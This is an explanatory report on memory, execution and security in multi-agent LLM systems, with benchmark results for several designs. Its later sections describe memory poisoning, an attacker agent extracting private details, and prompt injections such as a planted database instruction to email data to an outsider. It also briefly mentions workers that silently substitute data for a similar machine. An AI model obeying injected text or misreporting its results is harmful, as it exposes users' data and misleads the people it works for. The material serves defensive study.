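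The system can usually discard the running state when the task ends, but the other three kinds of memory are useful only if it keeps them. Han and colleagues use psychologists' terms for these three: episodic memory for events, semantic memory for facts and procedural memory for ways of doing things.

### A store that only the orchestrator reads

The small-agents system that Żywot and colleagues built stores its running state in four categories: the analysis of the question, previous steps, tool results and subgoals. The orchestrator and the workers all write to this store, but only the orchestrator reads it.

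At every turn, the software builds a new prompt for the orchestrator from two messages. One contains the orchestrator's instructions, and the other contains the original question, the analysis it wrote at the start, and short records of the completed steps. The orchestrator therefore works from a reconstruction of the task, not a running conversation. Each worker receives its own instructions and a short task description, writes one response and stops.

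In the ferry case, worker 1 could store C's new name, but worker 2 would not receive it unless the orchestrator included it in a subtask. This gives the developer one place to control what the workers learn. But if the orchestrator carelessly leaves something out of a subtask description, a worker can miss information that is already in the store.

The paper tested the store by removing it from the version in which only the orchestrator wrote out its reasoning:

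| Benchmark | Questions | Correct with the store (%) | Correct without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 60 | 55.0 | 36.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 198 | 58.6 | 50.5 |
| GAIA, practical tasks with tools | 165 | 23.0 | 21.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 200 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| MuSiQue, facts from several documents | 200 | 14.0 | 18.0 |

Removing the store lowered scores on AIME and GPQA, probably mostly because the system lost its initial analysis of the question. Żywot and colleagues instead say that long chains of reasoning need accumulated context. This is doubtful because, with the orchestrator reasoning, the system made no tool calls on AIME and only five on GPQA, so the store had almost no results to accumulate. On MuSiQue, where the system searched constantly, removing the store raised the score by eight questions, a difference small enough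 to be chance. The experiment is decent evidence for carrying a plan forward, but it provides little evidence about the value of storing search results.

### LEGOMem: separate procedures for the orchestrator and the workers

Han and colleagues at Microsoft studied procedural memory, which has to last from one task to the next, using OfficeBench, a set of 300 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents and spreadsheets. A team made up only of GPT-4o agents first attempted 148 of these tasks without memory. A model then wrote one full-task memory for each of the 93 successful runs, recording the task description, the plan, what each worker did, the final answer and a brief reflection. The researchers also extracted 250 subtask memories, each covering only one worker's part.

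To find relevant memories, the system uses an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The basic version works as follows:

1. Software compares the new task's description with the stored ones and selects the five closest full-task memories.
2. The orchestrator receives these in full and writes a plan.
3. The software takes the subtask memories out of the same past tasks and gives each worker those that belong to its role, three per worker.
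4. The orchestrator assigns subtasks one at a time, and can replan if progress stalls.

On the other 152 tasks, the researchers varied who received memories. The success rates are averages over three runs:

| Who receives memories | GPT-4o throughout (%) | GPT-4o orchestrator with GPT-4o-mini workers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No component | 45.83 | 35.31 |
| Workers only | 49.78 | 35.31 |
| Orchestrator only | 53.29 | 47.59 |
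| Orchestrator and workers | 58.44 | 48.03 |

The orchestrator's memory mattered more in both teams, and in the mixed team it accounted for nearly all of the gain. In one task, which was to find the earliest email, the team without memory stopped after reading the first message, while the team with memory read them all and compared their times. The failure came from the plan, so better instructions for the email worker would not have helped much.

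The small workers' memories alone added nothing, partly because the basic version retrieves memories by the similarity of the overall task, not the subtask. Comparing three ferry operators resembles comparing three airlines, but a procedure for searching an aviation database doesn't help a worker find sailings. A second version searches again for each subtask when the orchestrator assigns it. With memories for workers only, this raised the mixed team's score from 35.31% to 40.35%. A third version avoids repeated searches by drafting a plan first and retrieving the workers' memories before execution starts. It reached 39.69%. When the orchestrator also had memory, the three versions scored within about three points of each other.

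The case for dividing memory by role is weaker than the headline results suggest. The researchers adapted an older method, Synapse, to give every component complete logs of similar past tasks. With GPT-4o throughout, Synapse scored 58.11%, against 58.44% for basic LEGOMem and less for LEGOMem's other two versions. The division helped more when GPT-4o-mini filled every role, where LEGOMem scored 38.16% and Synapse 32.24%. Smaller models apparently have more trouble finding the useful part of a long log. However, GPT-4o had produced all the successful runs, so the smaller model was also learning from a stronger one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the results may not hold for current models, which handle long inputs better.

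### Fugu-Ultra: isolated within a workflow, shared between workflows

Within a Fugu-Ultra workflow, a worker's transcript contains only its own tool calls and their results. The worker receives another worker's output only if the access list includes that output. But when a later request in the same conversation starts a new workflow, every worker in it can read the tool calls from earlier workflows.

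The isolation is meant to prevent what Sakana AI calls *orchestration collapse*, in which later workers follow the approach of the first worker to act in the environment because its actions are in their context. In the login-fault example, if GPT-5.5's context had contained all of Opus's steps, it might have focused on the server code as Opus did, and the customer would have paid for two models to try the same approach.

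If workers were completely isolated, they would have to reopen the same files and rediscover the same facts after every user message, so Fugu-Ultra shares the record of finished workflows with them. Sakana AI gives reasons for both the isolation and the sharing when it introduces them, but no measurements of either. The isolation covers only transcripts. Workers act in the same environment, so one can find files that another has changed, but no record of why.

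When a single model asks a customer's program to run a command, the result can go back only to that model. In Fugu-Ultra, any worker may make such a tool call, but the customer's program returns every result to the same endpoint. The system therefore has to track which worker made each call and where that worker is in the workflow. If worker 1's accident results went to worker 2, worker 2 would receive results it never requested, and worker 1 could not continue. The results would also bypass the access list. To prevent this, the orchestrator keeps the chosen models, their subtasks and the access lists throughout the exchange.

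### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The information a harness carries from one call to the next can affect results even when a system uses only one model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which a model gets no instructions and has to learn the rules by acting. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

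The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also applies *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% is from "max" and the 99.9% from "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison:

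| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At equal effort the gap is at least 35 points, so the difference in effort doesn't explain it. Extra tools probably don't explain it either, because ARC Prize enables none by default and declares any exceptions. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences within the right-hand column are weak evidence. The Provider Adapter also cost less, at \$17,332 against \$26,098 for the max setting.

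Retained reasoning and compaction changed together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. In the bottom row, where effort is "none", the Provider Adapter still adds 61.5 points. If the model writes no private reasoning at that setting, there is hardly any to preserve, so most of the gain must come from compaction or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the history.

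OpenAI had tested the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. This test, too, gives no separate score for each feature. September's Standard harness may differ from July's, but the direction of the result is the same.

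Missing information may be only part of the explanation. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards it also puts them in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained to rely on written notes might be affected less. The companies' interfaces also complicate the explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface without these features.

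OpenAI wants evaluations to use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare providers, and argues that a future general intelligence should manage with it. Both kinds of score are useful, provided nobody compares one kind with the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

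Memory management, broadly defined, is still the most plausible cause of most of the gap. But a single model played the games in both conditions, so the result doesn't show that dividing memory among several components helps.

### Lost details and outdated entries

A component has to write its summary before it is clear what later steps will need, so it can omit something important, as Worker 1 did when it left the charter off the accident list. Astra's notes in the Standard harness were unusually precise. One read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time, the player's position and whether the player was carrying anything. But anything the model left out was unavailable later unless the harness had kept it elsewhere. Storing the original beside the summary, as the ferry system does, helps if the summary contains enough for the planner to tell when to open the original.

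A stored fact can also become outdated between the time one component writes it and another reads it. The shopping assistant described by Pitman de Castro and colleagues records a changed preference as a new entry linked to the old one, without overwriting it, and treats only the newest as active. This preserves the history without giving the orchestrator two contradictory preferences. It doesn't help if a customer's taste changes and the customer never mentions it, and the paper warns that old preferences can become noise.

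The paper tested memory across sessions with thirty synthetic customers, who revealed preferences in one session and made a vague request in the next. A model judged how well the recommendations matched those preferences, and restoring the memory raised the average score from 4.07 to 5.60 out of 10. The judge used the preferences from the first session, so the stored entries were never out of date, and the test doesn't measure the risk that they could be.

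### False entries and leaks

An attacker who can get a false entry into the store may influence tasks that start much later. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier attacks. AgentPoison placed a few malicious examples in an agent's long-term memory or document collection, where they could trigger harmful behaviour. MINJA planted malicious records using only ordinary queries to the agent, without direct write access.

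Restricting who reads the store offers limited protection against false entries. In the small-agents design, only the orchestrator would read a false entry, but it writes every worker's instructions, so the error could still affect the workers. In LEGOMem, a false procedure could reach both the orchestrator and the workers whenever a new task resembled the one it supposedly described. If entries recorded their origin, such as the tool result they came from, the harness could at least exclude entries from untrusted sources.

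Private information can also move the other way, out of one component's memory and into another's output. Liu and colleagues measured this with teams of four to six agents, using 25 tasks based on synthetic documents that contained 104 personal details. One agent, the target, received the private document. Another, the attacker, had instructions that presented collecting information as necessary for the task. Models often refused when the researchers told them openly to steal personal data. The remaining agents cooperated.

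The agents worked for up to ten rounds. In each round, an agent received its own last response and memory note, along with the responses of its neighbours in the topology. No agent could read another's memory note. A detail could reach the attacker only if the target put it in a response, either directly or through other agents that repeated it. In one task, the document was an adoption certificate, and the team could explain the purpose of a unique identifier on such certificates, as the task required, without the child's name or date of birth.

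The leak rate is the percentage of all private details that appeared in the attacker's final output, or that a judge model could reliably infer from it. For teams of six, averaged over different positions of the attacker and target, the rates were:

| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every agent linked to every other | 25.32 | 18.70 | 4.49 | 4.27 |
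| Star with links around the outside | 23.64 | 14.98 | 2.64 | 3.20 |
| Star: all messages pass through a hub | 23.18 | 16.35 | 2.24 | 4.06 |
| Circle | 16.99 | 12.82 | 3.31 | 3.74 |
| Tree | 15.14 | 12.42 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| Chain | 12.95 | 11.45 | 2.22 | 4.08 |

The model affected leakage at least as much as the topology did. The ranking of topologies is also unreliable for the models that leaked little. The tree had the highest leakage rate with GPT-4o-mini but was among the safest topologies with Llama.

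Distance from the target explains most of Llama's pattern. With the target at one end of the chain, the leak rate was 21.80% for an attacker next to it and fell with each step away, to 13.46%, 6.41%, 3.53% and, at the far end, 1.28%. Direct neighbours in the chain leaked about as much to each other as agents in the complete network did. Dense networks seem to leak more mainly because they place more agents next to the target.

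A system with an orchestrator and separate workers is a star network. With Llama, a worker obtained 30.77% of the details when it targeted the orchestrator and 12.82% when it targeted another worker. Keeping workers apart therefore reduced the leak but did not stop it, because the orchestrator passed on part of what it received. Ending the exchange early would not help much, because most leaks occurred in the first two or three rounds.

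Llama leaked dates, times and places most readily, names seldom, and social security or credit-card numbers almost never. This is probably because of its safety training. If so, that training would do little to protect confidential details that don't look like personal data, such as a delivery date or project location. The harness can protect them more reliably by keeping them out of the context of any component that doesn't need them.

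## Execution: carrying out subtasks and combining the results

A worker's context window contains only what the planner and the harness put there, so worker 2 may well search for accidents too unless the planner mentions that worker 1 is covering them.

### From assignment to return

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In the ferry system, worker 2's subtask was only to find each operator's yearly sailings. A fuller version might look like this:

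| Part | Instruction to worker 2 |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find how many sailings A, B and C each made in every year from 2016 to 2025 |
| Output format | One row per operator and year, with the source; write "not found" where a figure is missing |
| Tools and sources | Use the search tool; prefer port statistics and annual reports to news articles |
| Boundaries | Leave accidents to worker 1; stop after 15 searches |

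With the shorter instruction, the worker could return one average per operator, which would hide the gap in C's figures after 2022.

Simon Willison, a software developer, published an example from a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He had asked it to change how his blog displays edits. The main agent first sent a subagent to find the relevant code, with a prompt that listed four kinds of code to look for, named the directories to search and suggested keywords.

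The worker then runs the same loop as the single ferry model, but on a smaller task. In Anthropic's system, workers reason after each result about its quality and what is still missing, and they can call several tools at once. They are prompted to start with short, broad searches because they tended to write long, specific ones that found little. The loop ends when the worker writes a report or reaches a limit, though workers in early versions often kept searching after they had enough information.

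A misleading tool description can lead a worker to take the wrong approach from the start. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

The worker usually returns a condensed report. For code, long documents and data, Anthropic recommends that the worker save the full output and return only a reference to it, as worker 1 did with the accident list. The lead agent then doesn't have to pass the material through its own context, where details could get lost.

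#### Merging the reports

If all workers return rows in a fixed format, ordinary software can join them and remove duplicates. If they return prose reports, a model has to combine them, and combining was the weakest skill of the orchestrators in *SwarmBench*.

Merging correct reports can still produce a wrong answer. Suppose one report says C had 12 accidents from 2016 to 2025, six of them by the end of 2022, and worker 2 found 60,000 sailings from 2016 to 2022. Dividing 12 by 60,000 gives 20 accidents per 100,000 sailings, but the correct rate for the years both reports cover is 10, because only six of the accidents happened in those years.

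*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. When a worker couldn't get data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the parent agent used it without noticing the substitution. If workers had to record the period their data covers in a required field, ordinary software could catch many such mismatches.

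A second model can check the parts that software can't. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Multiagent orchestration*, suggests this for a job with many contracts. One agent reads each contract, and a second agent reviews every contract for omissions, including those in which the first agent found nothing. The system redoes any work that fails the review. If an agent can't read a contract, the final report lists it as not covered, so the user doesn't assume that the agent read it and found nothing.

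### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. In June 2025, it worked as follows:

1. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory store, because the harness cuts off the context if it exceeds 200,000 tokens.
2. It writes a subtask for each worker and typically starts three to five workers in parallel.
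3. Each worker searches in its own context window and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it starts further workers or changes its strategy.
5. When it has enough, the harness passes the report and the documents to a *citation agent*, which finds the places in the documents that support the claims.
6. The user receives the report with its citations.

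The citation agent does a narrower job than a general checker. It may find that no document supports a sentence, but looking for citations won't reveal that the report omits something important, such as the charter of B's ship to A. Anthropic describes the step as ensuring proper attribution, but gives no error rate for it.

#### Early faults and effort rules

Early versions started as many as 50 workers for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with too many updates. Workers also repeated each other's searches when their instructions were vague. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

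More detailed subtasks reduced the duplication. For the excess of workers, Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's prompt:

| Type of query | Workers | Tool calls per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 |
| Complex research | More than 10, with clearly divided tasks | No figure given |

The ferry request is a direct comparison, so it would get two to four workers. These rules are only text in a prompt, and the lead agent can break them.

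Anthropic's developers began testing with about 20 queries, enough to detect large effects, such as a rise in the success rate from 30% to 80%. A model then graded the outputs for accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and use of tools. Human testers found that the agents chose websites optimised for search engines over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. The automated tests had missed this problem, and the developers responded to it by adding guidance on source quality to the prompts.

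Restarting a long run after an error would have wasted the completed work, so the harness saves regular checkpoints and resumes from the point of failure. When users complained that the agents missed obvious information, the developers couldn't tell whether the searches, the sources or the tools were at fault until they recorded every step. They also had to introduce new versions gradually, because an update could break runs already in progress.

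#### Waiting for the slowest worker

The lead agent waited for a whole set of workers to finish before it continued. It couldn't redirect them while they worked, and they couldn't coordinate with each other, so one slow search could delay the whole system. The risk of delay grows with the number of workers. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of being very slow, the chance that at least one will be is about 19% with four workers and about 40% with ten.

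Anthropic expected asynchronous execution to eventually be worth the added complexity, but its *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, includes sample code for a research system that still waits for every worker to finish.

Anthropic's developer platform now offers two alternatives. In the first, subagents keep their history after they report, so the lead agent can send them follow-up messages and, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, check back with them in the middle of a job. Schmid's *How Agents Manage Other Agents* describes the tools this design needs, including separate ones for starting, messaging, waiting for and stopping a subagent. In the second, the lead agent writes a program that runs many agents in the background. The lead agent can talk to the user while the program runs, but it can't send those agents follow-up messages.

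On the platform, subagents can't delegate further, and a session can have at most 25 subagent threads at a time, not counting agents in background programs. The platform is for outside developers, so its features don't show that the Research product has stopped waiting for its workers.

Anthropic has also become more cautious about delegation. In October 2026, it advised developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. GitHub made its Copilot command-line tool delegate more selectively, and reports fewer unnecessary handoffs and fewer repeated searches. The faults of 2025 were evidently not limited to one product or one generation of models.

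### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Security is another reason to separate the planner from the workers. A *prompt injection* is text that a model follows as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority to give one, such as whoever wrote a web page. Models receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and nobody has found a reliable way to make them follow only the instructions. If a port's website contains hidden text asking for the user's files, a single model with search and email tools may email them.

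A planner that never reads the page can't follow instructions hidden in it, and a worker that reads the page but has no email tool can't send anything. The ferry system offers only the second protection, because its planner reads the workers' reports, and a worker misled by the hidden text may copy the malicious instruction into its report. The lead agent in Anthropic's Research system also reads its workers' findings, so it has the same weakness.

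#### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023) proposed a stricter separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them and replaces untrusted text with variable names.

To summarise an email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch the latest message, which the controller stores as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary. The controller may pass a quarantined model's output directly to the privileged model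 only if software can verify that it is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. One programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. The displayed summary could also trick the user into copying private data to a malicious website.

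#### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the dual-model pattern. Suppose the user asks the system to find the press officer on C's website and send her the draft comparison. The planner's steps are correct, but an injection on the page can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

The researchers' own system, CaMeL, addresses this, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads any untrusted data:

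```
page    = fetch_page("operator C, press contacts")
address = quarantined_model("Find the press officer's email", page)
send_email(to=address, attachment=draft)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Because `address` depends on `page`, it counts as untrusted. A security policy can forbid `send_email` from using an untrusted recipient, or require the user's approval first.

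CaMeL's basic guarantee is *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted data can't add steps to the program. Where the planner wrote an "if" statement, the data can still determine which branch runs. The policies add protection by restricting where data may go, but somebody has to write and maintain them, and users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything. Neither protection ensures that the data is true, so a malicious page could still give a false number of sailings.

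Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model in both roles, but using different models can improve privacy. A small quarantined model could run on the user's own computer, so the planner's provider would never receive the private documents.

#### Six patterns and their limits

CaMeL is one of several designs that follow a rule set out by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns:

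| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never reads their results | Influence the choice through the user's own prompt |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, a yes or no | Falsify the answer for the malicious document |
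| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | Change the value of a variable |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change data inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

The patterns protect a system by restricting which tasks it can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

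Like any plan made in advance, a CaMeL program can't add a step when the results make one necessary, such as a search under C's new name. This limitation was the main cause of failure in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

#### When several protected agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. They used three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

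The database agent and the orchestrator ran their programs unchanged. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the extra email.

In multi-CaMeL, each message between agents contains instructions, which the receiving planner can read, and variables, which it can't. The interpreter rejects instructions that depend on any tool's output.

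They tested it with 949 attacks per model and configuration on a version of AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, that divides the tools among several workers. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | No CaMeL (%) | CaMeL in each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
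| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The older mid-range models account for nearly all of the improvement. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may be due more to limited ability than to resistance, since it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 blocked every attack without CaMeL, but the benchmark didn't adapt its attacks to the model, and participants in a large public competition had found successful attacks against every frontier model tested there. For the strongest models, CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a better reason to use it than the results in this table.

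The protection considerably reduces the agents' success rate. On 112 AssetOpsBench tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered it by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the strongest two. The agents ran without any security policies, so these figures don't include the effect of blocked actions or approval requests. They also cover only control-flow integrity, not CaMeL's defence against a substituted address.

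The guarantee also depends on the interpreter correctly tracking where data came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, for example when an untrusted condition decides whether a variable changes. Multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

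A product that advertises isolated workers may provide much less isolation than this. On Anthropic's developer platform, agents have separate conversation histories but share a file system and a sandbox, the closed environment in which their code runs. A developer can restrict which outside services a predefined agent may use, but an agent that the lead agent creates during a run gets the lead's tools. A worker that has read a malicious page could therefore save a file that a more powerful agent later opens.

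### How errors accumulate over twenty steps

Blocking malicious text doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, and small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step needs all the earlier ones to be right, and each succeeds 98% of the time if they are. The probability that the whole task succeeds is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

Now add a checker that catches and repairs 80% of errors and never damages a correct step. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the success rate rises to

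$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.2)^{20} = 0.996^{20} \approx 0.92.$$

A checker that raises no false alarms cannot lower the success rate. If a checker also turned 1% of correct steps into errors, the success rate would be 76%, and most of the gain from checking would disappear.

The calculation also assumes that the checker catches 80% of the errors that workers actually make. This assumption can fail if the checker and the worker have the same blind spots. Suppose half of the errors come from a shared misunderstanding, and the checker misses all of these but catches 80% of the rest. It then catches only 40% overall, and the task succeeds 79% of the time. If they share every blind spot, the success rate falls back to 67%. A developer who tested the checker on artificial mistakes could easily overlook this.

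Correlation between the steps themselves does less harm, and it can make the whole task more reliable than the simple calculation suggests if errors cluster in the same runs. If 98% is only each step's average success rate, the whole task can succeed anywhere from 60% of the time, when no two failures ever occur in the same run, to 98%, when all failures occur in the same runs. With a checker that actually catches 80% of the errors at every step, the range is 92% to 99.6%. Errors that the worker and checker share make the whole task less reliable than the simple calculation suggests.

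Using a different model as the checker should reduce shared blind spots, as when Claude Opus 4.8 found that GPT-5.5 had tested a leftover server. But it doesn't help if both models rely on the same false source. For example, a citation agent would approve a claim that a worker had copied accurately from one of the low-quality websites Anthropic's testers noticed.

Formal mathematics has a much better kind of checker. In 2026, Claude agents produced a computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. The work involved 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Anthropic puts the agents' output at about six billion tokens. If each theorem had carried a 2% chance of an undetected error, the whole proof would almost certainly have been wrong. But the agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in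 which ordinary software checks every logical step, so an agent's misunderstanding can't cause the checker to accept an invalid proof. People still have to confirm that the final statement and its definitions express the theorem they intended.

In the ferry comparison, software can check that each accident rate uses accidents and sailings from the same years, but it cannot check in the same way whether a port reported its sailings correctly.

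## Measured gains, costs and failures

The best-known figure in favour of dividing a system comes from Anthropic's Research feature, in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 workers. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that this arrangement outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reported that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. The gain may therefore come from using more tokens, dividing the work, or both.

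### What the 90.2% figure compares

The 90.2% is a relative gain. If the test's scores run from 0 to 100%, the single agent can't have scored above about 53%, because a 90.2% improvement on a higher score would exceed 100%. Anthropic doesn't report either system's score, the number of questions, or how many tokens each system used.

Anthropic gives the example of listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The divided system split the task among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. The task suits parallel workers unusually well because it consists of many lookups that don't depend on each other. Anthropic says its system excels at this kind of question and that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel.

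The two multiples imply that a multi-agent system uses roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent (15 divided by 4), though this is a rough guide because people probably give the two kinds of system different tasks. A fairer test would let the single agent use as many tokens as the team, for example by searching for longer or choosing the best of several attempts, but Anthropic did not report one.

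Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to using more tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. This correlation doesn't prove that a single agent with more tokens would have done as well, because its context window might fill up before it could use them. In that case, separate windows let a system use more tokens on the question. The model also matters, since upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

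### Comparisons with matched budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and task prompts throughout, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Besides a single agent, there were four arrangements:

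- *independent*: workers never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them;
- *centralised*: an orchestrator directs the workers and combines their results;
- *decentralised*: all agents exchange messages in rounds of debate;
- *hybrid*: an orchestrator directs workers that can also send each other some messages.

| Benchmark | Single agent's average score (%) | Relative change when divided |
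|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% (independent) to +80.8% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8 | −35% (independent); +0.2% (centralised); +9.2% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9 | −11% (independent) to +5.6% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | not stated | +2% (independent); −19% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | mostly above 45 | −15% to −2% |
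| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70% (independent) to −39.1% (hybrid) |

The logs from the first and last benchmarks suggest why the results differ so much. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the item, in three turns. The centralised system assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. In financial analysis, a single agent ran one search after another but did not search widely enough, while workers could examine different kinds of evidence about a merger at the same time. HTN-Orchestrate's results fit this pattern, since parallel subagents helped with web research but not with physics.

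Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each worker in a team got fewer rounds than a single agent did. They didn't match tokens. Coordination overhead, which they treat as added computation, was 58% for independent workers, 285% for the centralised system and 515% for the hybrid, relative to the single agent. The 80.8% gain in finance therefore doesn't show how much dividing the work helps when computation is equal. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain by unequal computation, though part of them may come from splitting a fixed number of rounds among several agents.

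The paper's statistical model also suggests that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rule of thumb at best. On WorkBench, the single agent was well above it and the decentralised system still did better. The single agent was above it on PlanCraft too, but those tasks are unusually sequential, which could explain the loss without any threshold. In cross-validation, the statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of cases it had not been fitted to. The two software benchmarks used just 20 tasks per combination. The strongest language models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

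#### Do divided systems multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs, rather than the increase in wrong answers. The failure rate of divided systems was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

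Results varied widely around that average. On PlanCraft, the share of failed tasks rose from 43.2% with one agent to 83.0% with independent workers, a factor of 1.9. In finance, it fell from 65.1% to 36.9% with an orchestrator, a factor of 0.57. The independent arrangement is also a weak comparison, since few developers would combine several reports without checking whether they agree.

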